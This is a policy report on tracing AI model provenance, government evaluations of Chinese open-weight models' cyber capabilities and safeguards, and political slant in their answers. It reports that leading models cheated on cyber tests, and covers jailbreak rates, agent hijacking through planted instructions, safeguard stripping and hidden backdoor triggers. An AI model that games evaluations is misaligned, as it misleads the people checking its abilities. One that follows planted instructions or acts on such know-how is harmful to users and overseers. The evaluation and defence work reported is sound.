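A file hash is a short string calculated from a file's contents. Two different files practically never produce the same string under a modern method such as SHA-256, so a match is close to proof that a product contains an exact copy. DoorDash uses hashes to check that a model file is the one it expects. Hashes are easy to defeat when used for tracing, because compressing the model or changing one weight out of trillions gives a completely different string.

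Comparing the weights themselves can detect altered copies. Training starts from random numbers, so two models trained separately end up with unrelated weights, while a fine-tuned model stays close to its base. A common measure is cosine similarity:

similarity = (u · v) ÷ (|u| × |v|)

Here u and v are the two lists of weights. The top multiplies matching entries and adds up the results, and the bottom divides by the lengths of the two lists. Identical lists score 1, and large unrelated lists centred on zero score almost exactly 0. If fine-tuning moves the weights by 5% of their length in a direction unrelated to the original weights, the score is 1 ÷ √(1 + 0.05²), or about 0.999.

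Merging often leaves the base just as visible. Developers usually merge models that share an ancestor, because averaging unrelated networks tends to produce nonsense. If two firms fine-tune the same base and someone averages the results, then:

merged weights = base + ½ × (first firm's changes) + ½ × (second firm's changes)

The whole base is still there, and only the changes have shrunk.

In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) tested all 210 pairs among 21 open-weight models and correctly identified every related pair. Someone hiding a model's origin can reorder its neurons, which doesn't change its answers but defeats an entry-by-entry comparison of its weights with another model's. The team's second test handles this by matching neurons that respond alike, and it still worked after they retrained individual layers from scratch. But the sample was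 small, and few of the models' makers had any reason to hide a relationship.

A badly chosen comparison can lead to a false accusation. In January 2026 the head of a Korean AI firm alleged that Upstage, one of South Korea's national champions, had built its Solar Open model on Z.ai's GLM. He cited a very high similarity between certain scaling weights in the two models. But these weights typically start at 1 in every model and stay positive. If they average 1 with a typical spread of 0.2, two unrelated sets have a similarity of about 1 ÷ (1 + 0.2²), or 0.96. Upstage opened its training records and the accuser apologised.

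The larger obstacle is access, because Anysphere has not published Composer 2's weights. A regulator would need a legal power to obtain them or to send an evaluator to run the comparison on the company's premises. Even with full access, comparing weights cannot detect distillation, in which a developer trains a student model on a teacher model's answers, because the student never contained the teacher's weights. For example, DeepSeek has published small models made by training Qwen and Llama models on answers from its own R1. A comparison of weights would link them to Alibaba or Meta but not to R1.

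### Fingerprints in a model's answers

An investigator who cannot access the weights can question the product and study its answers. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2025) used as few as eight questions to identify which of 42 model versions an application was running, with more than 95% accuracy. The method works best when the product contains one of the versions on its list. A heavily retrained model may match none of them.

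*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test for whether one model was derived from another. The test compares how often the two models' outputs agree on the same prompts with how often those of unrelated models do. Across more than 600 models, it found 80% to 90% of the true derivatives, and 90% to 95% of the models it flagged were derivatives. The models had at most 4 billion parameters, so it is unclear how well the test would work on a model the size of Kimi K3.

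The test's positive results would also be less reliable in a market where derivatives are rarer. Suppose a regulator screens 1,000 products, of which 100 contain a derivative of the model in question. If the test catches 85% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the others (a rate assumed for illustration), it produces 85 correct flags and 45 false alarms. About a third of the flagged products would not contain a derivative. The regulator could use these results to decide which firms' records to request, but they would be far too weak to justify a fine.

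Product makers can also make the fingerprint harder to recognize without meaning to. Further training changes the model's answers, hidden instructions change the style of those answers, and many products switch between several models depending on the task.

The evidence is even thinner for distillation. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) tried to identify a student model's teacher from a short list of candidates. Shared phrases did not reliably identify the teacher, although grammatical patterns carried over from teacher to student. The method can only work if the true teacher is on the list, and real student models often learn from several teachers.

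Investigators have traced distillation mostly through records. American laboratories told Congress in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with the laboratories' models. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents to trace the practice, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. A regulator investigating the distillation of an open-weight model would have less evidence, because the firm could run that model on its own machines and nobody else would have a log.

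### One rule and four products

Suppose a legislature bars hospitals from buying any product "developed using" Kimi K3 until outside evaluators have tested the model. Four domestic firms sell software that writes up doctors' notes.

| What the product contains | Do the words "developed using" cover it? | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| K3, unmodified | Almost certainly | File hash, or the product's answers |
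| K3, fine-tuned on medical notes | Yes | Comparison of weights |
| A merge of that model with another K3 derivative | Probably, if indirect use counts | Comparison of weights |
| A new domestic model trained on K3's answers | Arguable | The firm's training records |

If a rule covers only products "developed using" a model, a company that sells unmodified K3 might argue that it developed nothing and merely runs the model. A drafter can prevent this by writing "containing or developed using". A fine-tuned version fits "developed using" best, but its hash would no longer match the original model's, so the regulator would need the weights to identify it.

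The firm that sells the merge may never have downloaded K3. It could have combined two models from Hugging Face whose medical-sounding names didn't mention Moonshot. The rule should say whether it covers such indirect use and whether ignorance is a defence. If ignorance is a defence, firms have a reason not to ask where their models came from. A fairer version might excuse a firm that checked its suppliers' declarations and compared weights, which takes little effort when the files are public.

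The distilled model is hard to classify because its maker used K3, in the ordinary sense of the word, but the product contains none of K3's weights. If the law covers the distilled model, the same wording may also cover a model whose training data happened to include K3 answers copied from the web. Read literally, it could even cover ordinary hospital software written by a programmer who used K3 as a coding assistant. Under the same wording, many Chinese models would count as developed using American ones.

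A legislature could avoid most of this by defining the link to fit the rule's purpose. If it worries about something hidden in the weights, it can cover models that contain or descend from K3's weights, which includes the merge but not the distilled model. If it worries about patients' data reaching Beijing, it should ask who runs the model, and where the weights came from hardly matters. A rule about distillation needs to require developers to keep training records, and probably to set a minimum share of training data that comes from K3, because a regulator can't reconstruct the records or the share from the product.

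### The American disclosure plan

The Trump administration is considering whether to make American companies say publicly that they use Chinese models, according to three people cited in a Reuters story of 18 November, which NDTV carried as *Trump Administration Weighs Forcing US Firms To Disclose Chinese AI use*. The Treasury and the White House science office have discussed the idea. Companies such as Airbnb would post the information on their websites. It was unclear whether the idea was gaining support or would become a formal rule.

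The plan appeals to officials because it would discourage reliance on Chinese models without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. Customers would also learn which model a product uses, which they now discover only by accident. A false statement on a company's website is the kind of deception that the Federal Trade Commission already pursues. The plan might still anger Beijing, as the Chinese Embassy in Washington responded that China opposes politicising trade and technology, and that doing so would stifle progress in AI.

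Customers would learn little about risk from a notice that gave only the model's country of origin. Airbnb, which says it runs Qwen only through American providers, would post the same notice as a company that sent its customers' messages to a server in China. The notice would be more useful if it also named the model's version and host. The plan as reported also leaves open whether a derivative of a Chinese model counts as Chinese. If derivatives don't count, a company could avoid the notice by switching to a renamed version from an American supplier, and the model would become harder to find than before.

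A "name and shame" approach could punish careful companies, because those that investigate their suppliers would have more to disclose than those that don't. The reported plan is aimed at companies, but Reuters found in September that a US government website was using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations.

A confidential inventory covering models from every country would suit a safety regulator better. Companies would have less reason to hide which models they use if only the regulator could see the list, and the regulator could also use it when an American model turned out to be faulty. But the inventory would do less to achieve what the administration wants from its plan, which is to discourage the use of Chinese models.

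## How can a regulator test a model whose developer does not cooperate?

Once a regulator knows which model a product contains, it has to find out what the model can do and how easily people can misuse it. As with the Hangzhou laboratory, officials don't need the developer's permission to test published weights. The American government does this through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (AISI). Neither can ban a model, but regulators and companies everywhere can use their published results.

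### Testing a copy of the weights

When someone tests a model through its developer's API, the developer can read the questions, close the account or change the model halfway through. CAISI avoided these problems with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 by downloading the weights from Hugging Face and running them on its own cloud servers, according to its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Z.ai therefore never saw CAISI's private test questions and cannot train its next model on them.

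A badly configured copy scores lower than it should. To rule this out, CAISI first reproduced the scores Z.ai had reported on two public science and mathematics tests. It also used weights compressed to 8-bit numbers, because Z.ai seems to run that version for its customers.

These tests measure the weights, not Z.ai's service, which may have extra filters. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) tested Moonshot's K3 on Moonshot's own service with its filter on, and as official weights on another company's servers without a filter. But the model's step-by-step reasoning was on only in the first set-up, so the filter alone may not explain any difference between the results.

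A tester who has the weights can also alter the model, as a criminal might. Researchers at Anthropic made Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, less likely to refuse requests and found that it could still do most of its normal work, as Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*.

### What only the developer can supply

Without the training data, testers often can't tell whether a model solved a problem or remembered the answer. Irregular, a private security-testing company, had GLM-5.3 look for flaws in open-source code. Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* reports that in roughly 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had partly relied on code it reconstructed from memory. A tester with the training data could check whether it contained that code. To work around not having the data, CAISI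 writes new tests and keeps them secret. In one of these, PortBench, models rewrite programs in a different programming language.

Testers also lack the developer's internal results. Z.ai published none for GLM-5.2 on hacking ability, safeguards or resistance to hijacking, so CAISI could not compare its findings in those areas with Z.ai's.

Developers that cooperate give testers much more access. Anthropic let AISI test its Mythos Preview model before release and later supplied a newer version, which was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks. American developers have also let testers use models with their external filters switched off.

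Early access to a model gives officials time to warn hospitals and software companies before the public can use it. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai's security partners had GLM-5.3 for about two weeks before the weights came out. But Z.ai chose those partners, and no foreign regulator could have made the company wait longer.

### From DeepSeek to GLM-5.2

CAISI published its first large evaluation of Chinese models in September 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* notes that CAISI ran the weights locally rather than through the developers' APIs. The best American model solved over 20% more software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

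The differences in security were larger. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that when testers used a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around refusals), DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. In CAISI's tests of agent hijacking, agents built on the same DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow instructions planted in material they read.

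CAISI next tested the capabilities and political censorship of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025. It called the model a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. Both models scored 40% on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, while OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 73.5%. On another cyber test, CVE-Bench, the improvement was more than modest: Kimi scored 50.5% and V3.1 scored 36.7%.

DeepSeek V4 Pro followed in spring 2026. By DeepSeek's own figures, it was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI used nine benchmarks in five fields, chosen before it saw any results, and found that V4 performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old. On GPQA-Diamond, a public science test, V4 scored 90% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On PortBench, which is secret, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. The gap may be wider on PortBench because DeepSeek tuned its model for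 well-known tests, because the answers to those tests got into its training data, or because PortBench is harder and so separates the two models better.

GLM-5.2 came out on 16 June 2026. CAISI judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at the time, level with GPT-5.2 (December 2025) overall and with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 (February 2026) on cyber tasks. Its safeguards were inconsistent. It refused most of 30 openly malicious requests but none of ten tasks that involved building an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. None of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks succeeded against it.

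### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

CAISI and UK AISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3's cyber capabilities on 23 July 2026, a week after Moonshot introduced the model and four days before it posted the weights. The assessment, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), gives "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup" as the reason for running only a selection of tests. The institutes may have been unwilling to send their private questions to servers they did not control.

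One test was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University with 41 tasks, all based on known flaws in one component of the Chrome browser. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 never achieved the most serious result, control of the target, while the American models achieved it in 20 tasks on average. CAISI's own report that month had put GLM-5.2 at 21% on the same benchmark, not 24%, so differences of a few points mean little.

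The institutes also had K3 attempt a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

| Model | Average step reached, out of 32 |
|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 |
| Most cyber-capable American models | 28.5 |

K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. In earlier tests, the two best closed models completed it in six and seven of ten. Ten attempts are too few to estimate a precise rate, and the 95% confidence interval for K3 runs from below 1% to about 45%. But a single success shows that K3 can complete the attack, and the institutes concluded that it can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone gives it initial access. The simulated network had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms.

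K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting either kind of task.

### How test scores become months

CAISI combines its benchmarks using item response theory, a method from educational testing. Each model is treated like a student with an ability θ, and each task like an exam question with a difficulty δ:

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. Software finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results together. The GLM-5.2 report used results from 35 models and 15 benchmarks. This method can place models on the same scale even if they were not all given the same tests.

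On the published scale, 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, a difference of 460 points:

10^(460 ÷ 400) ≈ 14

If V4 solves a task half the time, its odds of success are 1 to 1, and GPT-5.5's are about 14 to 1, or a 93% chance.

To convert points into months, CAISI plots scores against release dates and draws one trend line through the American models that set new records and another through the Chinese models that did. The lag is the time between the American models reaching a given score and the Chinese models reaching it. If GPT-5 was about level with V4, the best American score rose by roughly 460 points in eight months, or 58 a month. V4's margin of error of 28 points either way therefore equals only about half a month.

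The choice of tests matters much more than this margin, since the tests DeepSeek chose made V4 look six months more advanced. Two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, found that GLM-5.2 matched leading American models at investigating attacks and finding vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).

K3's place on the cyber scale is less certain because it is based on ExploitBench alone. If K3 is unusually weak at that kind of task, no other result corrects the estimate. CAISI gives the estimate a wider margin of error, but even that may be too small because the calculation assumes that one ability explains performance on every cyber task.

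### How far behind are open-weight models?

AISI's July 2026 study, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, uses a simpler method. It matches an open-weight model to a closed model with a similar score and counts the months between their releases. On 70 short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On the simulated company network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI had measured gaps of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the lag has probably shrunk. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has few such networks, and says its set-up probably underestimates open-weight models slightly.

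Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, made a separate estimate for Epoch AI, using the newer GLM-5.3.

| Tester | Model | What the tests covered | Approximate lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields | 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | All fields tested | 6 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attack | Almost 7 |
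| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 |

A model can be only a short time behind the best models and still be much less capable if those models have just improved sharply. When AISI tested Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it found some of the largest jumps in ability it had seen. Two months later, GLM-5.2 matched a model from just before the jump, but it scored 21% on ExploitBench, compared with 57% for Mythos Preview. AISI warned that its study could not predict whether open-weight models would make the same jump.

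In August, Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 54% on ExploitBench, more than double GLM-5.2's score. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that CAISI published its own assessment on 17 September and called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. In Anthropic's tests on the same benchmark, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the comparison because GLM-5.3 competes with its models, but the result is not flattering to Anthropic's own model.

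Z.ai achieved this jump by giving GLM-5.2 more practice on programming and security tasks, and other developers can do the same. K3's low score is therefore less reassuring, even if The Decoder's explanation for it is right. The Decoder suggested that K3 had little to learn from in this area because Moonshot had trained it on answers from Anthropic's models, whose filters block advanced hacking questions.

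GLM-5.3 seems further behind on longer attacks. It completed 3 of Irregular's 13 scenarios at least once, while leading closed models completed 9 of 10 and 12 of 12 in separate evaluations.

The best closed models have since improved again. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a better-protected network with no deliberately planted route for an attacker. Both OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run. The test still had no human defenders, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended, as Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) points out. AISI has so far reported results on this network only for OpenAI models, so the July figures may not describe the current gap.

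### What the scores leave out

The K3 comparison tested the American models without the filters used in their public versions. This is the right way to compare ability, because a refusal doesn't show whether a model could do the task. But the results are a poor guide to which model helps criminals more. Anyone with suitable hardware can get K3's full 32% on ExploitBench, while an ordinary customer of an American company would run into filters before getting near 76%.

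Most safeguard tests on Chinese models understate how easily people can misuse them, because the tests try to get around the safeguards with prompts, while someone who has the weights can remove them. CAISI therefore treats its results as a lower bound. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests.

Prompt-based tests are more useful to a hospital that wants to run a model unmodified. If the hospital's agent reads patients' emails, its resistance to hijacking is very important. The security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker of such weaknesses in December 2026. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that open-weight models were generally easier to manipulate, and that an American one, Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, had the worst result on planted instructions, at 94.3%.

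Models can also cheat on tests. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI looked for cheating on cyber tasks in five leading models and found it in all of them. Evaluators therefore need to read records of what the model did as well as count correct answers.

Even an accurate score does not show how much a model helps a person do harm. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes trials that compare people with and without access to a model. CAISI and AISI's published tests of Chinese models are mostly automated, which makes them faster and easier to repeat than such trials but leaves this question unanswered.

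Finally, test results usually arrive after the model is available for anyone to download. CAISI says it finished its tests of GLM-5.2 22 days after the model's release and published a summary nine days later. Its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking took 36 days to appear. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wants the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of a major release, according to a Chinese translation of its report in 虎嗅网's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026). K3's assessment took seven days and covered little, so a 72-hour assessment would probably cover even less. It could warn software companies quickly, but officials would need to revise it as more results came in.

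### Testers with a stake

When CAISI published its DeepSeek evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described it as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed American dominance. CAISI's instructions come from a presidential plan that also aims to keep the United States ahead. A foreign regulator has good reason to ask whether CAISI would publish a result that embarrassed the US government.

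Wang Shouyang of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and his team go further. They told Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, that security tests and published risk reports are "a typical tactic for manufacturing a chilling effect". In their view, American officials don't have to prove that a Chinese model has a backdoor, because companies will avoid any model they can't prove is safe. There is some evidence of such a motive. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote in July that agencies should use informal guidance to create fear, uncertainty and doubt about Chinese open-source models.

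But a score can be correct even if the evaluator had a bad motive, and critics can check it when the weights are published. Z.ai or a university in Shanghai could run ExploitBench on K3. When Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, it reported the same ExploitBench scores for GLM-5.2 and K3 as the joint assessment. Chinese evaluators have also reported weaknesses in Chinese models. AI45Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice (F1.5)* covered older models from Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax, among others, and found that none could complete a full multi-stage attack.

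CAISI has also published results that favour Chinese developers. In 2026 it found DeepSeek V4 cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, though in 2025 it had found that an American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. It also praised GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that a separate evaluation by SaferAI found GLM-5.2 a few months behind on capability and much further behind on safety.

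Some reasons for suspicion remain. Outsiders can't repeat tests on PortBench or CAISI's private sets of malicious requests. Shen (2026) notes in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the K3 assessment doesn't identify the American models behind its averages. AISI is a second evaluator, but it belongs to a close American ally and worked with CAISI on K3. The institutes could answer part of the criticism by naming the comparison models and letting a tester from a neutral country run the private tests under a confidentiality agreement.

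### What a small country could do with the results

A small country can use this evidence without its own version of CAISI. Its health ministry could require hospitals to check for a public evaluation before they adopt a model, and to give extra protection to any agent built on a model that attackers hijack easily. The ministry should rely most on results that two testers agree on or that anyone can repeat. Differences of a few points, or a lag of four months instead of six, are too uncertain to determine which model a hospital buys.

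A ministry could also repeat some tests itself. GLM-5.2 has 753 billion parameters, and its full file takes up 1.51 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*). The 8-bit version that CAISI used needs one byte per parameter, or about 750 gigabytes. That fits on one server with eight Nvidia H200 chips, which have about 1,130 gigabytes of memory in total. A ministry can rent such a server by the hour. The computing is cheap, and skilled staff would cost far more. AISI estimated that a long run on its simulated network would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro at the developers' prices.

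A test can be useful even if it covers only one ability. On 30 October 2026, Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own evaluation of how well GLM-5.3 writes attack code. It found the model more than twice as capable at this as its predecessor, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026). The finding agrees with figures from the developer, Z.ai, so Z.ai had not exaggerated the improvement.

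A country with less money would do better to test what larger institutes miss, starting with its own language. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes safety tests of K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash that produced 16,458 scored answers per model, all to tasks in English. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in Swahili or Khmer. Local doctors could write a few hundred questions about drugs and diseases common in their country, keep the questions private, and run them on every model a hospital wants to use, including American ones.

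Governments can also use the lag to plan their defences. If open-weight models stay four to eight months behind, one that can break into a network like Zero Energy could be available to download by mid-2027. A small country can't prevent that, but it can tell its hospitals and power companies now which systems to repair first.

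## Do models from authoritarian states carry risks of their own?

A model can do well on every test of capability and safeguards and still worry a government because of who can give its developer orders. This worry depends on four claims:

- The developer's home state can compel it to act against users.
- The state has a reason to do so.
- The order can take effect through the model.
- The user's country cannot detect the effect or undo it.

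China can compel its developers. Article 7 of its 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organisations to support and cooperate with state intelligence work, and no independent court would hear a developer's objection. Lawyers disagree about whether the law's general wording covers altering a product for foreign customers, but officials have other means of pressure. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) writes that the government can certainly stop a company from releasing weights, "whether through legal or other means". State entities have also invested in Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai, according to *Guided Intelligence*, a China Media Project study by Colville, Yang and colleagues, funded by a Swedish government agency.

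Any intelligence service would like to read foreign officials' conversations with a chatbot. The Chinese Communist Party also openly wants more influence over how foreigners talk about China. Colville and colleagues cite a Fudan University professor who argued in a Propaganda Department journal that generative AI could offer foreign audiences an alternative to "Western-centrism".

Sabotage is harder to explain, because a flaw planted in published weights would be in thousands of copies, and researchers could look for it for years. Its discovery would hurt every Chinese developer. Beijing could also lose the benefits that Webster attributes to open releases, including the use of Chinese technology in workflows around the world and pressure on expensive American rivals. A government preparing for war might accept that loss, but the motive seems weak in peacetime.

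How well each claim holds also depends on how the model reaches the user:

| Claim | Moonshot's own app | K3 on a domestic host | A product built on K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China can compel the developer | At any time | Usefully only before release | Usefully only before release |
| It has a reason to | Strong, because of the data | Some, for spreading its views | Less, because it can't predict the product |
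| The order can act through the model | Yes, on data and answers | Only through the weights | Only through the weights, and further training may weaken the effect |
| The user's country can't detect or undo it | Largely true | Partly true | Partly true, if it knows which model is inside |

An app's operator can also treat one user differently from the rest. Published weights are the same for everybody, so an order to target one ministry would require a hidden trigger that only that ministry was likely to set off.

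### What China requires before release

China's main rules are in the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect in August 2023. Article 4 requires AI services to "adhere to core socialist values" and forbids content that could incite subversion, endanger national security or undermine national unity. Under Article 17, providers whose services could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2023) explains.

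Developers file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which oversees online content. Colville and colleagues report that a developer must submit its rules for labelling and vetting training data, its test questions, and at least 10,000 sensitive keywords that make the model give an incomplete answer. Officials reportedly run their own extensive tests. Their exact criteria are secret, but in May 2025 a standards committee under the CAC published 31 criteria for a model's outputs.

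A set of sample test questions, which the committee appears to have written, shows what officials consider dangerous. The questions include how to promote democratisation in Taiwan through social media and how artists display controversial works in public. The only question about biological weapons is how to accuse a country, without evidence, of developing them.

These rules apply to services offered to the public in China. Posting weights on Hugging Face does not by itself trigger them, and neither does an American company hosting K3. But Moonshot also serves Chinese users, so unless it trains a separate version for foreigners, foreigners download a model that it prepared for the CAC. The download includes anything the model learned in training, though it may not include a keyword filter that runs on Moonshot's servers. The intelligence law binds Moonshot wherever its customers live, but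 an order under that law cannot change a copy on someone else's machine.

The same rules help keep foreign models out of China. No leading American model has the CAC's approval, according to the consulting firm Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026). The rules are not the only obstacle, because OpenAI and Anthropic refuse to serve users in mainland China. A Chinese company may still be able to use a foreign model for research or business products, because the rules exempt services that are not offered to the public in China.

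### Access to users' data

The argument that a state could compel a developer to help it is strongest for the developer's own app. Moonshot says it stores users' data in China, and DeepSeek passed Korean users' prompts to a ByteDance affiliate. Chinese officials could demand such records, and the users would probably never know. An unnamed American official told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek shares user information with China's surveillance services, but published no evidence. Data can also leak without an order from the state. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database containing chat histories that anyone on the internet could open.

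According to Semafor, Samm Sacks, an expert on Chinese technology policy, argues that safety depends on "who owns and operates" the server, not on who made the model. She is right about data access, because when a domestic company hosts the weights, neither the developer nor its government receives the prompts.

Her critics reply that a developer can influence users through the weights as well. The Manhattan Institute lists three ways: the model could repeat official views, write less secure code for some users, or contain hidden instructions. The evidence for each varies widely.

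### Censorship and official narratives

Chinese models repeat official positions more often than American ones. CAISI, the American testing centre, asks models politically sensitive questions and measures the share of Communist Party talking points their answers agree with. In its 2025 tests, DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with misleading talking points in 5% of its answers in English and 12% of its answers in Chinese, compared with 2% to 3% for American models, according to TechRepublic. CAISI ran the weights on its own machines, so a filter on DeepSeek's service cannot explain the difference.

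CAISI later tested Kimi K2 Thinking with a larger set of questions, so its scores are not comparable with the earlier ones. Kimi's answers agreed with about 26% of the talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. This pattern looks more like a by-product of rules written for users in China than an attempt by Moonshot to persuade foreigners. Such an attempt would probably have produced higher scores in Spanish and Arabic, since Beijing especially wants influence in developing countries.

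Colville and colleagues warn against assuming that foreign-language answers are neutral. They found that some Qwen models gave certain slanted answers only in English. DeepSeek refused to answer when they asked it in English how people could organise anonymous cross-border protests. When they left out the word "anonymous", it made a few suggestions and told protesters to obey local laws and respect public order.

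A tester who counts only refusals can miss this kind of influence. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) examined four generations of Qwen models that interpret images. Answers framed in line with the state's views increased with every generation, by a factor of five to seven overall, while refusals fell for three generations before rising again. Four generations are too few to establish a trend.

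Political slant seems to come mainly from post-training. Developers first train a base model to predict text, then use post-training to make it behave as an assistant. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, compared base and assistant versions of seven open-weight models. They described disputes between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's aircraft, and made each model choose which country had acted more justifiably. They swapped the countries' roles and order so that a preference for the defender or for the first country named would cancel out.

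Their scores are log-odds:

score = ln(probability of choosing China ÷ probability of choosing the other country)

On a scale where zero means no preference, the base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 scored −0.15, which means it chose China about 46% of the time. The assistant version scored +2.91, which means it chose China about 95% of the time. It favoured China much more strongly against the United States and Japan than against Indonesia or Venezuela.

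Qwen was the extreme case. Post-training moved two other Chinese models towards China, but only to roughly neutral, and it moved a fourth, 01.AI's Yi, away from China. All the models were small (7 to 9 billion parameters), and a forced-choice test may not reveal every preference a base model has. But the result suggests a buyer worried about slant should start from the base version, if the developer publishes one.

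The language of the question matters too. *Knowing Is Not Telling* (2026), a study of how models describe ethnic communities that live on both sides of a border, found one kind of political distortion only in models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. But a broader tendency to distort these communities' identities was stronger in Chinese than in English for every model it checked, including Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. Some of the distortion testers measure in Chinese therefore probably comes from Chinese-language text rather than the developer's political training.

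### Can further training remove the slant?

Developers who build on a Chinese model can change its political slant, but the evidence conflicts on how completely. Colville and colleagues tested models from ten companies, including some built on Chinese models, and found none completely free of official guidance. They write that removing a model's refusals left the slant in its answers. Their study was qualitative, so it does not measure how much slant remained.

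CTGT, a San Francisco company, got a better result from distillation when it trained a new model on answers from DeepSeek V4 Flash. It found that the censorship did not carry over, as Albergotti (2026) reports in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*. CTGT tested both models on 152 pairs of questions, each with one question about China and a similar one about something else. DeepSeek's model answered that there was no evidence that Uyghur detention camps existed, while CTGT's answered that the evidence showed the state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". The company tested only one pair of models and does not know why the censorship disappeared. It also sells distilled models, though it says these do not use Chinese models.

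These findings are compatible because a distilled model contains none of the original's weights, while a fine-tuned one contains nearly all of them. CTGT also designed its model for financial work, so its training data may have included little about Chinese politics.

Where a model is hosted can affect its answers, even without retraining. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' answers to 100 questions on subjects sensitive in China. DeepSeek-R1's answers differed significantly from those of a group of mostly Western models, but those from the version hosted by Amazon did not. Extra filtering by DeepSeek could explain this gap, but not the slant that CAISI found in weights it ran itself.

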